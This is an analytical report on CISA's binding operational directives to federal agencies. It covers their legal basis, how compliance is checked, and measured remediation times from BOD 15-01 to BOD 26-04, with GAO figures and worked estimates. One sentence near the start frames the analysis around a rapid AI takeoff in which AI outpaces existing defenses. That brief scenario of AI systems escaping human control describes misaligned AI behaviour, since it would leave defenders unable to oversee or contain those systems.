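# CISA binding operational directives and how quickly federal agencies comply

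## What a binding operational directive is and how compliance is checked

A binding operational directive (BOD) is a compulsory security order from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to federal civilian agencies. A directive may require agencies to fix a class of software flaw within 15 days, remove a company's products from their networks, or encrypt their websites. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS, writes the directives and follows up on them. DHS issued eight between May 2015 and April 2019, according to *Information Technology* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress. The numbering follows the fiscal year, which starts in October, so BOD 18-01 dates from October 2017.

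Most directives set deadlines, because attackers can keep using a known flaw until someone fixes it. When announcing a new patching directive in June, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. In a rapid AI takeoff, in which AI sharply speeds up its own development, defenders would have only until AI became too capable for existing defenses. Judging whether compulsory orders could harden government systems in that time depends a good deal on how long agencies have taken to comply so far and how reliable those figures are.

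### Legal authority and scope

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) grants the power to issue directives. Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *Public Printing and Documents* (2024), which contains the act, defines a directive as "a compulsory direction to an agency" to protect federal systems from a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, vulnerability or risk. This threshold is low enough that DHS need not wait for an attack. Section 3553 lets the secretary of homeland security use directives to set rules for reporting incidents, order the mitigation of "exigent risks", and impose other operational requirements. Section 3554 makes each agency head responsible for complying. Congress added in 2019 that DHS need not notify a private company before issuing a directive, which matters when an order singles out one vendor's products. A separate clause, from December 2015,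 covers emergency directives, which are faster orders for a specific serious threat.

Directives bind executive branch agencies, including independent regulators. The act's definition of an agency excludes Congress, the courts, the Federal Election Commission and GAO. The act also exempts national security systems, meaning those that serve intelligence, military command or weapons, or that hold classified information. It also exempts systems run by or for the Defense Department or an intelligence agency if a compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on its mission. In 2020 CISA tracked compliance at 99 agencies, from the Treasury to the Marine Mammal Commission. The list omits the Executive Office of the President, which must still comply.

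Contractors and cloud companies run some federal systems, and directives reach those systems through the agency. CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the 2021 order that created the known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, a list of flaws that attackers have been shown to use, applies to systems that third parties host on an agency's behalf. It makes the agency responsible for getting its suppliers to act. The patching directive of June 2026, BOD 26-04, works in much the same way. It does not apply to contractors, as the law firm Wiley noted in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), but CISA told agencies to review their contracts. Cloud providers also face rules from FedRAMP, the federal program that certifies cloud services. FedRAMP had planned to make new rules on handling vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period to January 2028. It decided to revise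 them after BOD 26-04 made clear that CISA would not accept so slow a schedule.

DHS shares its authority with two other bodies. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, sets the security policies that directives carry out, and its director can revise or repeal a directive that departs from them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes the technical standards. DHS must consult NIST on any directive that implements those standards and ensure that no directive conflicts with them. For several years, this consultation was limited. NIST officials told GAO that DHS often contacted them only one or two weeks before issuing a directive and did not always incorporate their technical comments.

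### From topic to closure

DHS adopted a five-step process for directives in June 2016, wrote it down in October 2017, and still called the document a draft in January 2020. As GAO describes it, the steps are these:

1. CISA staff choose a topic. The trigger may be a White House priority, a finding from a technical assessment, or a suggestion from the council of federal chief information officers. Staff then write a business case covering the risk, the likely attackers and the possible remedies, and sound out the agencies.
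2. Staff draft the directive, along with a template for agencies' progress reports. They may try the draft out on one or more agencies in a tabletop exercise. OMB, NIST and the DHS lawyers review the text, and the director of CISA signs it.
3. CISA notifies every affected agency by email and telephone within 24 hours of the signature. It may also send each agency a baseline evaluation of where it stands.
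4. Agencies file action plans and do the work. A CISA team reviews the plans, runs scans where a scan can settle the matter, sends out scorecards, and tells CISA's leadership each month which agencies have complied. OMB gets a monthly briefing and Congress an annual report.
5. CISA closes the directive once all agencies have met all its requirements, or once a law or a newer directive has replaced it. Completion does not end the duty: according to CISA officials, a directive stays in effect after agencies have fulfilled it.

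In GAO's account, notification is the only stage before agencies start work that has a time limit. CISA officials said they shorten drafting and review when the risk is high, as they did for a 2016 directive on network devices that hackers were targeting. Reporting to Congress was slow. By September 2019, Congress had received the reports for fiscal years 2016 and 2017, but OMB was still reviewing the one for 2018.

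### When an agency misses a deadline

CISA states in its guidance to BOD 22-01 that it "does not issue waivers or exceptions" for actions a directive requires. An agency that cannot patch a system in time has to take it off the network or isolate it.

Agencies that miss a deadline have mostly had to explain why. Under the 2015 patching order, a late agency had to send DHS a justification that listed the obstacles, the planned steps and a date for the fix, then report every month until it had fixed the flaw. Several other directives have similar clauses. If an agency does not cooperate, CISA can raise the matter with that agency's senior officials. DHS told GAO that it had done this 22 times since May 2015, with chief information officers or more senior officials. Agencies missed the 30-day limit on roughly 1,100 critical flaws between 2015 and 2019 under the patching order alone, so most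 late fixes cannot have led to a separate escalation, though one escalation may have covered many flaws.

The directives carry no fines. BOD 22-01, for example, required agencies to report their status but did not penalize those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. Only OMB has financial leverage over agencies. FISMA refers to a provision in Title 40 of the U.S. Code, *Public Buildings, Property, and Works*, that lets the OMB director recommend a smaller technology budget for an agency, hold back money that Congress has already appropriated, or appoint an outside agent to run the agency's technology contracts. Agencies often blamed their delays on old equipment that they could not afford to replace, so a budget cut would hardly have sped them up. In the one case that GAO describes, OMB instead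 contacted agencies that had listed money as an obstacle and discussed how it could help.

### Where the compliance data come from

In cyber hygiene scanning, CISA automatically probes agencies' internet-facing systems from outside, using a commercial tool to find vulnerabilities and an in-house tool to check web and email settings. Each agency receives a weekly report and, since June 2019, a daily notice of any newly detected flaw that CISA rates critical or high. Scans are the strongest evidence of how quickly agencies comply, because agencies don't produce the results themselves. But CISA warns that outside scans cannot find flaws that take internal access or a password to detect, which leaves a large gap. Scanning also depends on CISA having the right addresses and on agencies letting the scanner through, since a server that blocks the scanner can look much like a server with nothing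 wrong. CISA now requires agencies to keep that access open and to attest every quarter to the addresses and domain names they expose to the internet.

CISA monitors the inside of agency networks through Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), a program that DHS set up in 2012. CDM supplies agencies with monitoring tools that send their findings to an agency dashboard and then to a federal dashboard at CISA. Title 44 provides for DHS to install such tools at an agency's request. BOD 22-01 told agencies to automate their reporting on the KEV catalog through the federal dashboard. Any agency that had not switched to the dashboard by October 2022 had to update its status every two weeks in CyberScope, a separate reporting system. BOD 26-04 also calls for automated reporting to the dashboard, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).

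For the rest, agencies report on themselves through action plans, monthly updates, and statements that they have finished the work or never had the product in question. Each agency's overall security must also be independently evaluated every year, usually by its inspector general, and the evaluation tests a representative subset of its systems. Since January 2021, DHS has also had the power to hunt for vulnerabilities inside federal systems without the agency's permission. The statute does not require either of these checks to track fixes for each directive.

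### GAO's findings on validation

GAO examined five directives in effect in December 2018 and looked more closely at 12 agencies, chosen at random from those that had spent more than $30 million on cybersecurity in fiscal year 2017. CISA had used scans to validate compliance with two of the five directives, the 2015 patching order (together with its 2019 successor) and the 2017 order on email and web security. It relied on self-reports for the other three, which covered vulnerable network devices, software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and "high value assets", the systems that agencies consider most vital to their missions. CISA officials said that the network devices were often inside agency networks, where their scans could not reach, and that they had neither an automated way to check them there nor the staff to do it by hand.

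DHS reported that all agencies had completed the order on network devices by October 2018, but two of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample could not demonstrate that they had. The sample is small, and missing paperwork does not prove that a device was left vulnerable. Still, a self-reported compliance rate of 100 percent deserves less confidence than a lower rate measured by a scanner.

GAO made four recommendations, and its status page for the audit now lists all of them as implemented. DHS finalized its process document in March 2020, specifying when to consult NIST and other bodies. In July 2020 it changed a performance target for high value assets to separate configuration errors from structural weaknesses that take longer to repair, and in March 2021 it issued new guidance on assessing those assets. For validation, GAO recommended a strategy to check selected self-reports independently, concentrating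 on the greatest risks. CISA met this recommendation in April 2021 by adding such an approach to the process document, for use "as appropriate". GAO's entry does not give the number of self-reports CISA has checked since this change to its written procedure, so it is hard to say how much more reliable the later figures are.

CDM was supposed to close much of this gap, and it has closed part of it. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) surveyed the 23 large civilian agencies and found that the program had met two of its four goals. It was reducing agencies' exposure to known vulnerabilities and bad configurations, which 22 of the 23 agencies said it helped with, and it was improving the response to incidents. It had only partly met the two goals that bear on measurement, which were to give CISA a view of security across the government and to streamline FISMA reporting. On the first, 21 of the 23 agencies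 had not fully put in place the program's tools for network security and data protection. On the second, four agencies said that CDM had helped to automate reporting, while seven said that poor data quality hindered this and forced them to correct errors by hand.

GAO made four recommendations here too, including that CISA set milestones for dealing with the data quality problems. All four were still open as of May 2026. A month later, BOD 26-04 required agencies to report their fixes through the CDM dashboard.

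### How to measure speed

The simplest measure is the on-time rate, the share of required fixes that agencies completed by the deadline. It does not distinguish between a fix that was a day late and one that was a year late.

Time to remediate is the number of days it took to remove a risk by patching, reconfiguring or disconnecting a system. Sources report it as a median or a mean, and the two can differ widely. In the first year of the 2015 patching order, the median for critical flaws was 16 days and the mean was 53, because a few very slow cases raised the mean. The starting point also varies. The 2015 order gave agencies 30 days from the weekly report that told them of a flaw, but GAO's audit counted from the first detection, which could be several days earlier. Under the KEV catalog, the count starts when CISA lists a flaw, regardless of when the agency finds it on its own systems.

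A third measure is the time until nearly all the work is done, for instance until agencies have fixed 95 percent of the affected devices. It accounts for the minority of devices that stay unfixed long after most are done.

The last measure is the number of fully compliant agencies, meaning those with nothing left to fix. This measure puts large agencies at a disadvantage. In May 2019, one agency in GAO's sample had 10 web hosts and another had 2,848. If each host independently had a 99.9 percent chance of meeting the standard, the small agency would have a 99 percent chance of full compliance and the large one about 6 percent.

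An average repair time that leaves out open flaws can make an agency look faster than it is. In a hypothetical example, a scan finds ten flaws at an agency on the same day, and the agency has 30 days to fix them. It fixes eight, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 12 days, so the mean for the closed flaws is 48 ÷ 8 = 6 days. The other two are still open on day 100, so the mean for all ten will be at least (48 + 200) ÷ 10 = 24.8 days.

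| Measure on day 100 | Closed flaws only | All ten flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to remediate | 6 days | at least 24.8 days |
| Median time to remediate | 5.5 days | 6.5 days |
| On-time rate | 100% | 80% |
| Time until 90% are fixed | 12 days | more than 100 days |

The mean over closed flaws can also rise when an agency's systems become safer. If the agency fixes the last two flaws on day 300, its mean jumps from 6 days to 64.8, whereas leaving them open forever would keep it at 6. The median barely changes when the open flaws are included, because more than half of the ten were closed quickly. It therefore describes the typical flaw well but gives no information about the two that an attacker could still exploit.

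GAO's audit contains the best-known figures for the directives. Its DHS statistics give the median and mean time "to close" critical vulnerabilities in each year, but not how many were still open at the end of the year. If DHS left the open ones out, the means understate how long agencies took. The on-time figures are more reliable because GAO compares the roughly 2,500 flaws that agencies fixed within 30 days with all of the roughly 3,600 that the scans identified.

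## Deadlines for fixing flaws on internet-facing systems, 2015 to 2026

Two directives set deadlines for fixing the flaws that CISA's outside scans can detect. BOD 15-01, DHS's first directive, applied from May 2015 to April 2019. BOD 19-02 replaced it and stayed in force until June 2026.

### The 30-day order of 2015

Before BOD 15-01, agencies had no deadline for patching even critical flaws, according to GAO. DHS was already scanning their systems and sending weekly reports, but agencies often did not act on them. When the order came out, DHS knew of at least 360 critical flaws that agencies had left open for more than a month after learning of them, Federal News Network reported. Jeanette Manfra, then DHS's acting deputy undersecretary for cybersecurity, told Congress in 2017 that many had been open for over a year.

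The order gave agencies 30 days to fix each critical flaw, counting from the weekly report that first listed it. It covered the existing backlog as well as anything the scans found later. CISA's *BOD 15-01* page defines a critical flaw as one that scores ten out of ten on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a public standard for rating flaws. The base score reflects the flaw itself, including how easily an attacker can reach and use it and how much damage that would do. Further adjustments account for changes over time and the setting in which an organization runs the software. An attacker can typically use a critical flaw over the internet, with little effort and without a password. A flaw can score high without anyone using it in attacks, though DHS had seen attackers use several critical flaws against agencies.

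Agencies cleared most of the backlog within months. In November 2015, Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson said they had fixed nearly 99 percent of the 363 critical flaws identified in May, according to Nextgov's *DHS chief says critical vulnerabilities greatly reduced* (2015). That leaves about four or five after 167 days, but it doesn't show how many flaws they had fixed by the June deadline. From December 2015, Manfra said, the scans typically found about 40 critical flaws open at a time. The true drop was probably larger than from 360 to 40, because the first number counts only flaws more than a month old.

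The only average for the period before the directive comes from Chris Krebs, then the director of CISA. He credited the directive with cutting the average time agencies took to patch a critical flaw after an alert from 149 days to 20, according to FedScoop's *Why patch management now takes agencies 20 days instead of 149*. The 149-day figure is plausible if many flaws had been open for over a year, but FedScoop does not explain how CISA calculated it. The 20-day figure is close to GAO's average for the directive's second year and well below its average for the fourth.

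### Four years of results

GAO's table, based on DHS scanning data, covers critical flaws only and counts from the first detection.

| Year of BOD 15-01 | Closed within 30 days | Median time to close | Mean time to close |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 to May 2016 | 58% | 16 days | 53 days |
| May 2016 to May 2017 | 87% | 6 days | 18 days |
| May 2017 to May 2018 | 85% | 6 days | 13 days |
| May 2018 to May 2019 | 61% | 11 days | 34 days |

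Over the four years, the scans found about 3,600 flaws, and agencies took longer than 30 days to fix about 1,100 of them, or 31 percent. A few of these may still have met the directive's deadline, because GAO counts from detection, while the deadline runs from the weekly report.

GAO does not break the 3,600 flaws down by year. The four yearly on-time rates average 73 percent, but the overall rate is 69 percent, so the years with lower rates must have had more flaws. Based on these rates, an estimated 60 percent of the flaws, and about 900 of the 1,100 late ones, fell in the first and fourth years.

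The mean was two to three times the median in every year. GAO attributed this to a few extreme values, but 42 percent of flaws in the first year took more than 30 days to fix. Agencies that missed the deadline usually missed it by weeks or months. In the first year, half the flaws took 16 days or less and another 8 percent took between 16 and 30 days, so the on-time flaws added at most 0.5 × 16 + 0.08 × 30 = 10.4 days to the mean of 53. The late flaws added at least the other 42.6 days, so their average was at least 42.6 ÷ 0.42, or about 100 days, and at most about 125. The same calculation for the fourth year gives an average of between 65 and 85 days for late flaws.

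Many of these lingering flaws had no patch. Most of the flaws CISA had found over the years were on operating systems their makers no longer supported, according to CISA's *Remediate Vulnerabilities for Internet-Accessible Systems*. Agencies kept those systems mainly because they lacked the money to replace them in bulk. Manfra also named old technology as the biggest obstacle to meeting the deadlines, MeriTalk reported.

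The means may leave out flaws that were still open, but Manfra's figure of 40 open flaws can be used as a rough check. The scans found 3,600 flaws in four years, or about 2.5 a day. If 40 are open at any one time, each stays open for an average of 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16 days. That is close to GAO's 18 days for the second year, so any omission probably did not distort that year's mean by much.

The improvement after the first year is harder to interpret because GAO's table does not separate the old backlog from new flaws. A flaw that had already been open for two months in May 2015 could not count as fixed within 30 days of detection, no matter how fast the agency then fixed it. If the table includes the 360 or so old flaws, they could account for most of the first year's missed deadlines, since 42 percent of 900 flaws (the yearly average) is about 380. In that case, much of the jump from 58 to 87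 percent came from clearing the backlog, and the on-time rate for new flaws may have risen less.

The 12 agencies that GAO examined in detail improved similarly, fixing about 61 percent of flaws on time in the first year and about 90 percent in the second. In the third year, four of them had no critical flaws. One agency cut its average time to fix a flaw from about 60 days to about 17.

### Did the shutdown cause the fourth-year decline?

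In the fourth year, the on-time rate fell from 85 to 61 percent. DHS blamed the partial government shutdown that began on December 22, 2018, and lasted 35 days, because many of the employees who fix flaws were on furlough. Several agencies reported this problem to CISA, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2019), a quarterly progress report. The shutdown explains some of the decline but looks too short to explain all of it.

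Suppose the scans found new flaws at an even pace. The shutdown could have delayed a fix past 30 days only if the scans found the flaw during the shutdown or in the 30 days before it. That window was 65 days, or 18 percent of the year. Even if agencies had missed the deadline for every flaw found in that window, and otherwise done as well as the year before, the on-time rate would have fallen only to about 70 percent. For the rate to fall to 61 percent, they would have had to miss the deadline for as many flaws as the scans found in 103 days.

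The mean, which rose by 21 days, gives a similar result. A 35-day shutdown can directly delay a fix by at most 35 days, so about 60 percent of the year's flaws would have had to stay open through the entire shutdown to produce that rise. A burst of new flaws that winter, or a backlog when staff returned, could also account for part of it.

DHS's quarterly figures also raise doubts. They use a stricter measure than GAO's table, counting critical flaws as on time only if fixed within 15 days, and high-severity flaws, the next level down, only if fixed within 30. Agencies fixed 52 percent of flaws on time in fiscal year 2018 but only 32 percent from October to December 2018, although the shutdown covered just the last ten days of that quarter. By the end of March 2019, the rate had risen to 38 percent.

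The 38 percent appears to be a running total for the fiscal year, because DHS reported 33 percent for high value assets in the same quarter even though agencies had fixed three of seven flaws on time, or 43 percent. If it is a running total, the rate for January to March alone was above 38 percent, and agencies did better in the quarter that included most of the shutdown than in the one before. However, some of the shutdown's effect could show up in the earlier quarter, since a flaw found in December may have had a January deadline.

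DHS's second reason for the low rates was that no directive yet required agencies to meet this stricter standard. That explains why the rates are so far below GAO's, but not why they fell from 52 to 32 percent, because no directive required the standard in either period. The shutdown probably made the fourth year worse, but something else had slowed agencies down before it began. A larger number of new flaws may have done so, but this is hard to test without yearly counts.

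### The 15-day order of 2019

On April 29, 2019, CISA issued BOD 19-02, which cut the deadline for critical flaws to 15 days and set the first deadline for high-severity flaws, at 30 days. CISA (2019) explained that the average time between a flaw's discovery and its use by attackers was shrinking. Its guidance for organizations outside the federal government cited industry estimates that this average was 15 days. An agency that took all the time allowed would therefore have been no faster than the average attacker, and possibly slower, since a scan may find a flaw some time after its discovery.

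The new order also counted the deadline from a flaw's first detection instead of from the weekly report, according to CISA's *BOD 19-02* page. FedTech (2019) pointed out that agencies would still have to wait for the weekly report to learn of a flaw, and that the wait could use up nearly half of the 15 days. CISA largely eliminated this delay by introducing daily notices in June 2019.

In 2015, a flaw needed a score of ten to be rated critical. By June 2022, CISA was taking each flaw's rating from the newest version of CVSS available for it, and version 3 rates a flaw critical from 9.0 and high from 7.0. Because the label came to cover more flaws, counts of critical flaws from different years are not directly comparable.

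BOD 19-02 did not cover flaws inside an agency's network or on systems that users reach through a virtual private network. CISA's scanner could check only fixed, public IPv4 addresses, not addresses that change or use the newer IPv6 format. If nothing responded at an address, CISA labeled it "dark" and checked it again only every 90 days. Agencies could dispute a finding by sending evidence, such as a screenshot showing the operating system. If CISA accepted the evidence, it removed the finding from the main report for a year, after which the agency had to submit its evidence again.

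When an agency missed a deadline, CISA sent it a remediation plan that already listed the overdue flaws. The agency had three working days to add what was holding up each fix, what it was doing to reduce the risk in the meantime, and when it expected to finish. CISA considered three days enough because agencies should have started planning well before the deadline. The directive set no limit on the completion date, and CISA was willing to work with agencies case by case. In early 2020, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, a part of DHS, had three open flaws on cameras gathering evidence in an active investigation. Switching the cameras off to patch them could have jeopardized the case, so the agency tentatively put the fix off until August, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2020).

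The same document describes how CISA escalated overdue fixes. Staff contacted the agency one or two days after the deadline and again five working days later. If that failed, CISA went to the agency's chief information security officer after another five working days, to its chief information officer ten working days after that, and to the senior official accountable for risk after ten more. A critical flaw could be open for about two months before CISA contacted that last official. DHS reported that escalation helped close findings faster.

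### Results after 2019

DHS used the 15- and 30-day limits for its performance goals before and after BOD 19-02 made them mandatory, so three fiscal years can be compared.

| Fiscal year | DHS target | Critical and high-severity flaws fixed on time |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 80% | 52% |
| 2019 | 70% | 59% |
| 2020 | 70% | 75% |

The 2019 target was originally 90 percent, according to DHS's *2018-2019 Agency Priority Goals*. DHS later lowered it to 70 percent, although both directives required agencies to fix every flaw on time.

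Most of the improvement in 2019 came after the new order. The cumulative share of flaws fixed on time rose from 38 percent at the end of March to 50 percent at the end of June and 59 percent at the end of September. If each quarter had the same number of flaws, agencies fixed about 44 percent on time in January to March, 74 percent in April to June and 86 percent in July to September. These are rough estimates, but DHS also reported a substantial rise after the order took effect. Some of the rise was to be expected, because agencies previously had twice as long to fix critical flaws and no deadline for high-severity ones.

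The running share of flaws fixed on time reached 77 percent in June 2020, DHS reported, then slipped. In the final quarter, agencies fixed 343 of 488 flaws on time, or 70 percent, according to DHS's *Strengthen Federal Cybersecurity* (2021). The other 145 were late or still open. The rate for the year was 75 percent, compared with 87 percent in 2016 to 2017, but the earlier rate covered only critical flaws, and agencies had twice as long to fix them.

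In later testimony to Congress, Easterly (2024), then CISA's director, credited the agency's scans and its CDM monitoring program with driving the mitigation of over 15 million severe vulnerabilities across the federal government in fiscal year 2023. She did not say how many were found or how long agencies took to fix them, so the total cannot be used to calculate an on-time rate. In late 2020, the scans were finding serious flaws on internet-facing systems at a rate of about 2,000 a year. CISA may have counted the two differently, but most of the 15 million were probably inside agency networks, where BOD 19-02 did not apply.

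CISA revoked BOD 19-02 on June 10, 2026, when it issued BOD 26-04. By then, CISA no longer considered severity scores a sufficient guide to what agencies should fix first. BOD 19-02 had given agencies 15 days to fix every critical flaw, whether or not attackers were using it, and left them to set priorities among those flaws. According to CISA's announcement, the new directive requires agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer work on lower-risk ones.

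## Orders to replace devices, remove software and repair critical systems

Three directives from 2016 to 2018 went beyond routine patching and required agencies to replace old hardware, remove one company's software and repair design weaknesses in their most valuable systems. By their own reports, agencies took about two years to secure their firewalls and routers but only seven months to remove the software.

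### Firewalls and routers

In September 2016, DHS gave agencies 45 days to secure their network infrastructure devices, the firewalls and routers that carry and filter traffic. Attackers had turned to these devices as desktop computers and servers became more secure, according to CISA's *BOD 16-02* page. From a compromised router, they can steal or alter data more effectively and with less chance of being noticed. The directive covered hacking tools aimed at firewalls, flaws in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance firewall, and tampering with ROM Monitor, the program that starts many Cisco devices.

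FCW's *Federal networks susceptible to router hacks, DHS says* (2018) recounts that unidentified attackers published code for exploiting several of the flaws in August 2016. Around the same time, a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency. DHS Secretary Johnson told agencies that attackers had already tried to use the flaws against federal networks. Trevor Rudolph, a White House cybersecurity official at the time, compared the alarm to the reaction to the 2015 hack of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce.

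DHS said Cisco had begun releasing patches in 2011, while Cisco told FCW that the flaws became public in 2014 and 2016. Even by Cisco's account, agencies had known about some of the flaws for around two years.

As under the 2015 patching order, agencies that missed the deadline had to explain the delay and send monthly updates, and DHS could raise the matter with an agency's deputy secretary. Six months after the order, agencies had fixed about half of the affected devices, according to GAO. CISA reported that they had finished by October 2018, nearly two years after the deadline, and had secured more than 11,000 devices. By these figures, agencies fixed about 30 devices a day in the first six months and about 10 a day after that.

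Five of the 12 agencies in GAO's sample reported finishing by the November 2016 deadline. Another five finished between April 2017 and October 2018, so the work took them at least six months. The remaining two could not show that they had finished. The agencies that finished on time may have had fewer devices, but GAO does not give the number at each agency.

CISA officials gave three reasons for the delay. Agencies had to replace large numbers of obsolete devices, which meant finding the money and buying new ones. Some of the devices were critical to an agency's mission, so staff could not switch them off before replacements arrived. Agencies also had to change default settings. Agencies fixed the first half of the devices by patching them and upgrading outdated software, which suggests that much of the slower half needed new hardware, although GAO gives no breakdown.

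Rudolph put some of the blame on manufacturers, whose devices needed staff to install updates by hand. He thought manufacturers could have solved many of the problems by sending updates automatically. That would have helped only with devices that still received updates. For obsolete devices, the obstacle was largely a lack of money, and in March 2019 DHS suggested that OMB give agencies extra funds to carry out current and future directives.

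### Kaspersky software

BOD 17-01, from September 13, 2017, ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky's security software. DHS was worried about ties between Kaspersky officials and Russian intelligence, and about Russian laws that let intelligence agencies compel the company's help. The Russian government could have used the software's access to federal computers, with or without Kaspersky's cooperation. The directive set three deadlines:

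- Within 30 days, agencies had to search their systems and report which Kaspersky products they had found, on how many machines, and how they had searched.
- Within 60 days, they had to send DHS a removal plan with a timeline, the costs, any replacement products, and any security functions that they would lose.
- Within 90 days, they had to start removing the software, unless DHS told them otherwise. They then had to report every 30 days until it was gone.

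The directive set no completion deadline, but by April 2018 every agency had either removed the software or stated that it had none. DHS formally declared the directive complete that July.

Agencies probably moved this quickly mainly because most had little or nothing to remove. All 12 agencies in GAO's sample completed their searches on time, and ten found no Kaspersky products. Of the other two, one removed them before its plan was due, and the other finished on December 6, 2017, a week before agencies had to start removing them. GAO does not offer this explanation, and its sample may not reflect how common the software was across the government. Uninstalling a program is also easier than replacing a router, and agencies could buy security software from other companies.

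Congress wrote a ban on Kaspersky products into law on December 12, 2017. The ban may have hurried some of the slower agencies, but all 12 in the sample had finished by that date.

The order was also easier to comply with because it covered only Kaspersky-branded products, so agencies could keep running Kaspersky code embedded in other companies' software. Seven months is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly agencies can remove a product that few of them use. Removing a product that most agencies depend on, or finding a component embedded in other products, would probably take much longer.

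### The most valuable systems

BOD 18-02, issued in May 2018, replaced a 2016 directive on high value assets and gave agencies 30 days to send DHS a ranked list of these systems. DHS would then examine selected systems in two ways. In a risk and vulnerability assessment, its staff look for weaknesses with methods such as scanning the network and sending test phishing emails. In a security architecture review, they study how the system is designed and connected to others. Agencies could not restrict the timing or scope of these assessments.

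After receiving a report, an agency had 30 days to fix every major or critical weakness. If that was impossible, the official accountable for risk had to sign a plan that justified the delay, described interim protections and set a completion date no more than a year away.

By the end of September 2019, DHS had completed 134 assessments and found 196 major or critical weaknesses. Agencies fixed fewer than one in five of these weaknesses within 30 days.

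| Status in early October 2019 | All agencies | GAO's 12 agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Major or critical weaknesses found | 196 | 86 |
| Fixed within 30 days | 36 (18%) | 22 (26%) |
| Fixed later | 85 (43%) | 32 (37%) |
| Still open | 75 (38%) | 32 (37%) |

Not all of these late fixes were violations, because an agency could comply by filing a plan in time. GAO criticized DHS's performance measure for ignoring this option. By that measure, agencies fixed about 30 percent of serious weaknesses within 30 days, against a target of 45 percent. GAO does not explain why this figure is higher than the 18 percent in the table, but the two may cover different periods.

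Many of the weaknesses had no patch. DHS named poor network segmentation as a common problem, which lets an intruder who gets into one part of a network move easily to others. Dividing up a network can require new equipment and a new design, which staff must then test with everything connected to it. Another common weakness was that employees fell for phishing emails, and training them takes time. One agency in GAO's sample expected to need more than a year to redesign its network, although the directive limited plans to one year.

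DHS also fell behind on its own part. Agencies had listed 851 high value assets by October 2019, and CISA placed 212 of them in the top tier, whose failure would have a critical impact on the nation as well as the agency. DHS had to carry out both kinds of assessment on each of these 212 assets every three years, or about 141 assessments a year. It completed 61 in fiscal year 2018 and 73 in 2019. The comparison for 2018 is a little harsh, because CISA defined the tiers only after that fiscal year had ended. At the 2019 pace, a full round would have taken almost six years. The program's manager told GAO that DHS did not have the resources to do them all.

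Outside assessors or the agencies themselves would examine the other 639 systems, but they could not begin until CISA issued the standards, which it did not expect to do before the end of fiscal year 2020.

Because of this backlog, DHS probably missed more serious weaknesses than it found. It found an average of 1.5 per completed assessment, so the 150 assessments it missed over the two years might have revealed another 220. The true number could be lower if DHS assessed the riskiest systems first. A 30-day deadline could not speed up the repair of a weakness that no one had looked for. To harden these systems quickly, the government would have needed more assessors as well as faster repairs.

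### Unsupported edge devices

CISA addressed obsolete hardware again on February 5, 2026, with BOD 26-02, which requires agencies to remove edge devices that their manufacturers no longer support. CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026) defines edge devices as technology that sits on a network's boundary and is accessible from the internet or other outside networks. Examples include firewalls, routers, and the gateways employees use to connect remotely. Once support ends, the manufacturer stops looking for defects and issuing patches, so a newly discovered flaw may remain unpatched for as long as the device is in use.

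Decipher's *US Gov Directive Cracks Down on Unsupported Edge Devices* (2026) reports that CISA called the threat to agencies with unsupported edge devices "substantial and constant" and said it knew of widespread attacks on the devices by advanced groups. Removing them will not stop every attack at the network's edge, because new devices can also be misconfigured. Decipher mentions a Russian campaign, described by Amazon researchers in December 2025, that targeted misconfigured devices.

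The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Shifts Federal Cyber Security Landscape with Sweeping Mandate* sets out the timetable:

1. Immediately, agencies must update devices running unsupported software to a supported version, if one exists and the update would not disrupt critical functions.
2. Within three months, by May 5, 2026, they must report which devices they have from a CISA list of unsupported models. CISA has not made the list public.
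3. Within 12 months, by February 5, 2027, they must remove the devices on that list whose support has ended by then. They must also extend their inventories to all other unsupported edge devices and to those that will lose support within a year.
4. Within 18 months, by August 5, 2027, they must remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified.
5. Within 24 months, by February 5, 2028, they must have a process for continuously finding such devices and removing them before support ends.

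The directive also covers network hardware that contractors manage for agencies. It exempts operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment, and services bought through FedRAMP's marketplace. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy points out that agencies will have to pay most of the replacement cost. Those short of money may therefore face the same obstacle as in 2016.

So far only the deadline for the first inventory has passed, and CISA does not appear to have published any results. It has promised to track compliance and support agencies, according to *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices* (Paganini, 2026).

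The pace that agencies managed after 2016 was much closer to the new timetable than to the 45 days of BOD 16-02. The table compares the two directives. For BOD 16-02, the figures at 12 and 18 months are rough estimates. The lower ones assume that agencies worked through the second half of the devices at an even pace, and the higher ones assume that they halved the number left every six months.

| Time since the order | What BOD 26-02 requires | Progress under BOD 16-02 |
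|---|---|---|
| 45 days | Updates under way | All fixes due; 5 of 12 sampled agencies reported finishing |
| 3 months | Inventory of listed devices | No figure |
| 6 months | No new deadline | About 50% of devices fixed |
| 12 months | Listed devices removed | Roughly 67% to 75% |
| 18 months | All identified devices removed | Roughly 83% to 88% |
| 24 months | Continuous process in place | 100% reported by agencies |

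If agencies work at the same pace this time, a quarter to a third of the listed devices will still be in place at the 12-month deadline, and some unsupported devices will remain after 18 months. Agencies could be slower, because many of the devices in 2016 needed only a patch, while an unsupported device usually has to be removed. More devices will also lose support and add to the total. But agencies now have an inventory step and a list of models to look for, and they can use manufacturers' support dates to budget for replacements in advance.

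Agencies have about eight times as long to remove the listed devices as they had to secure their routers under BOD 16-02, so a higher on-time rate than in 2016 would not by itself mean that they had become faster. The time they take to remove 95 percent of the devices would be a better basis for comparison, if CISA publishes enough data to calculate it.

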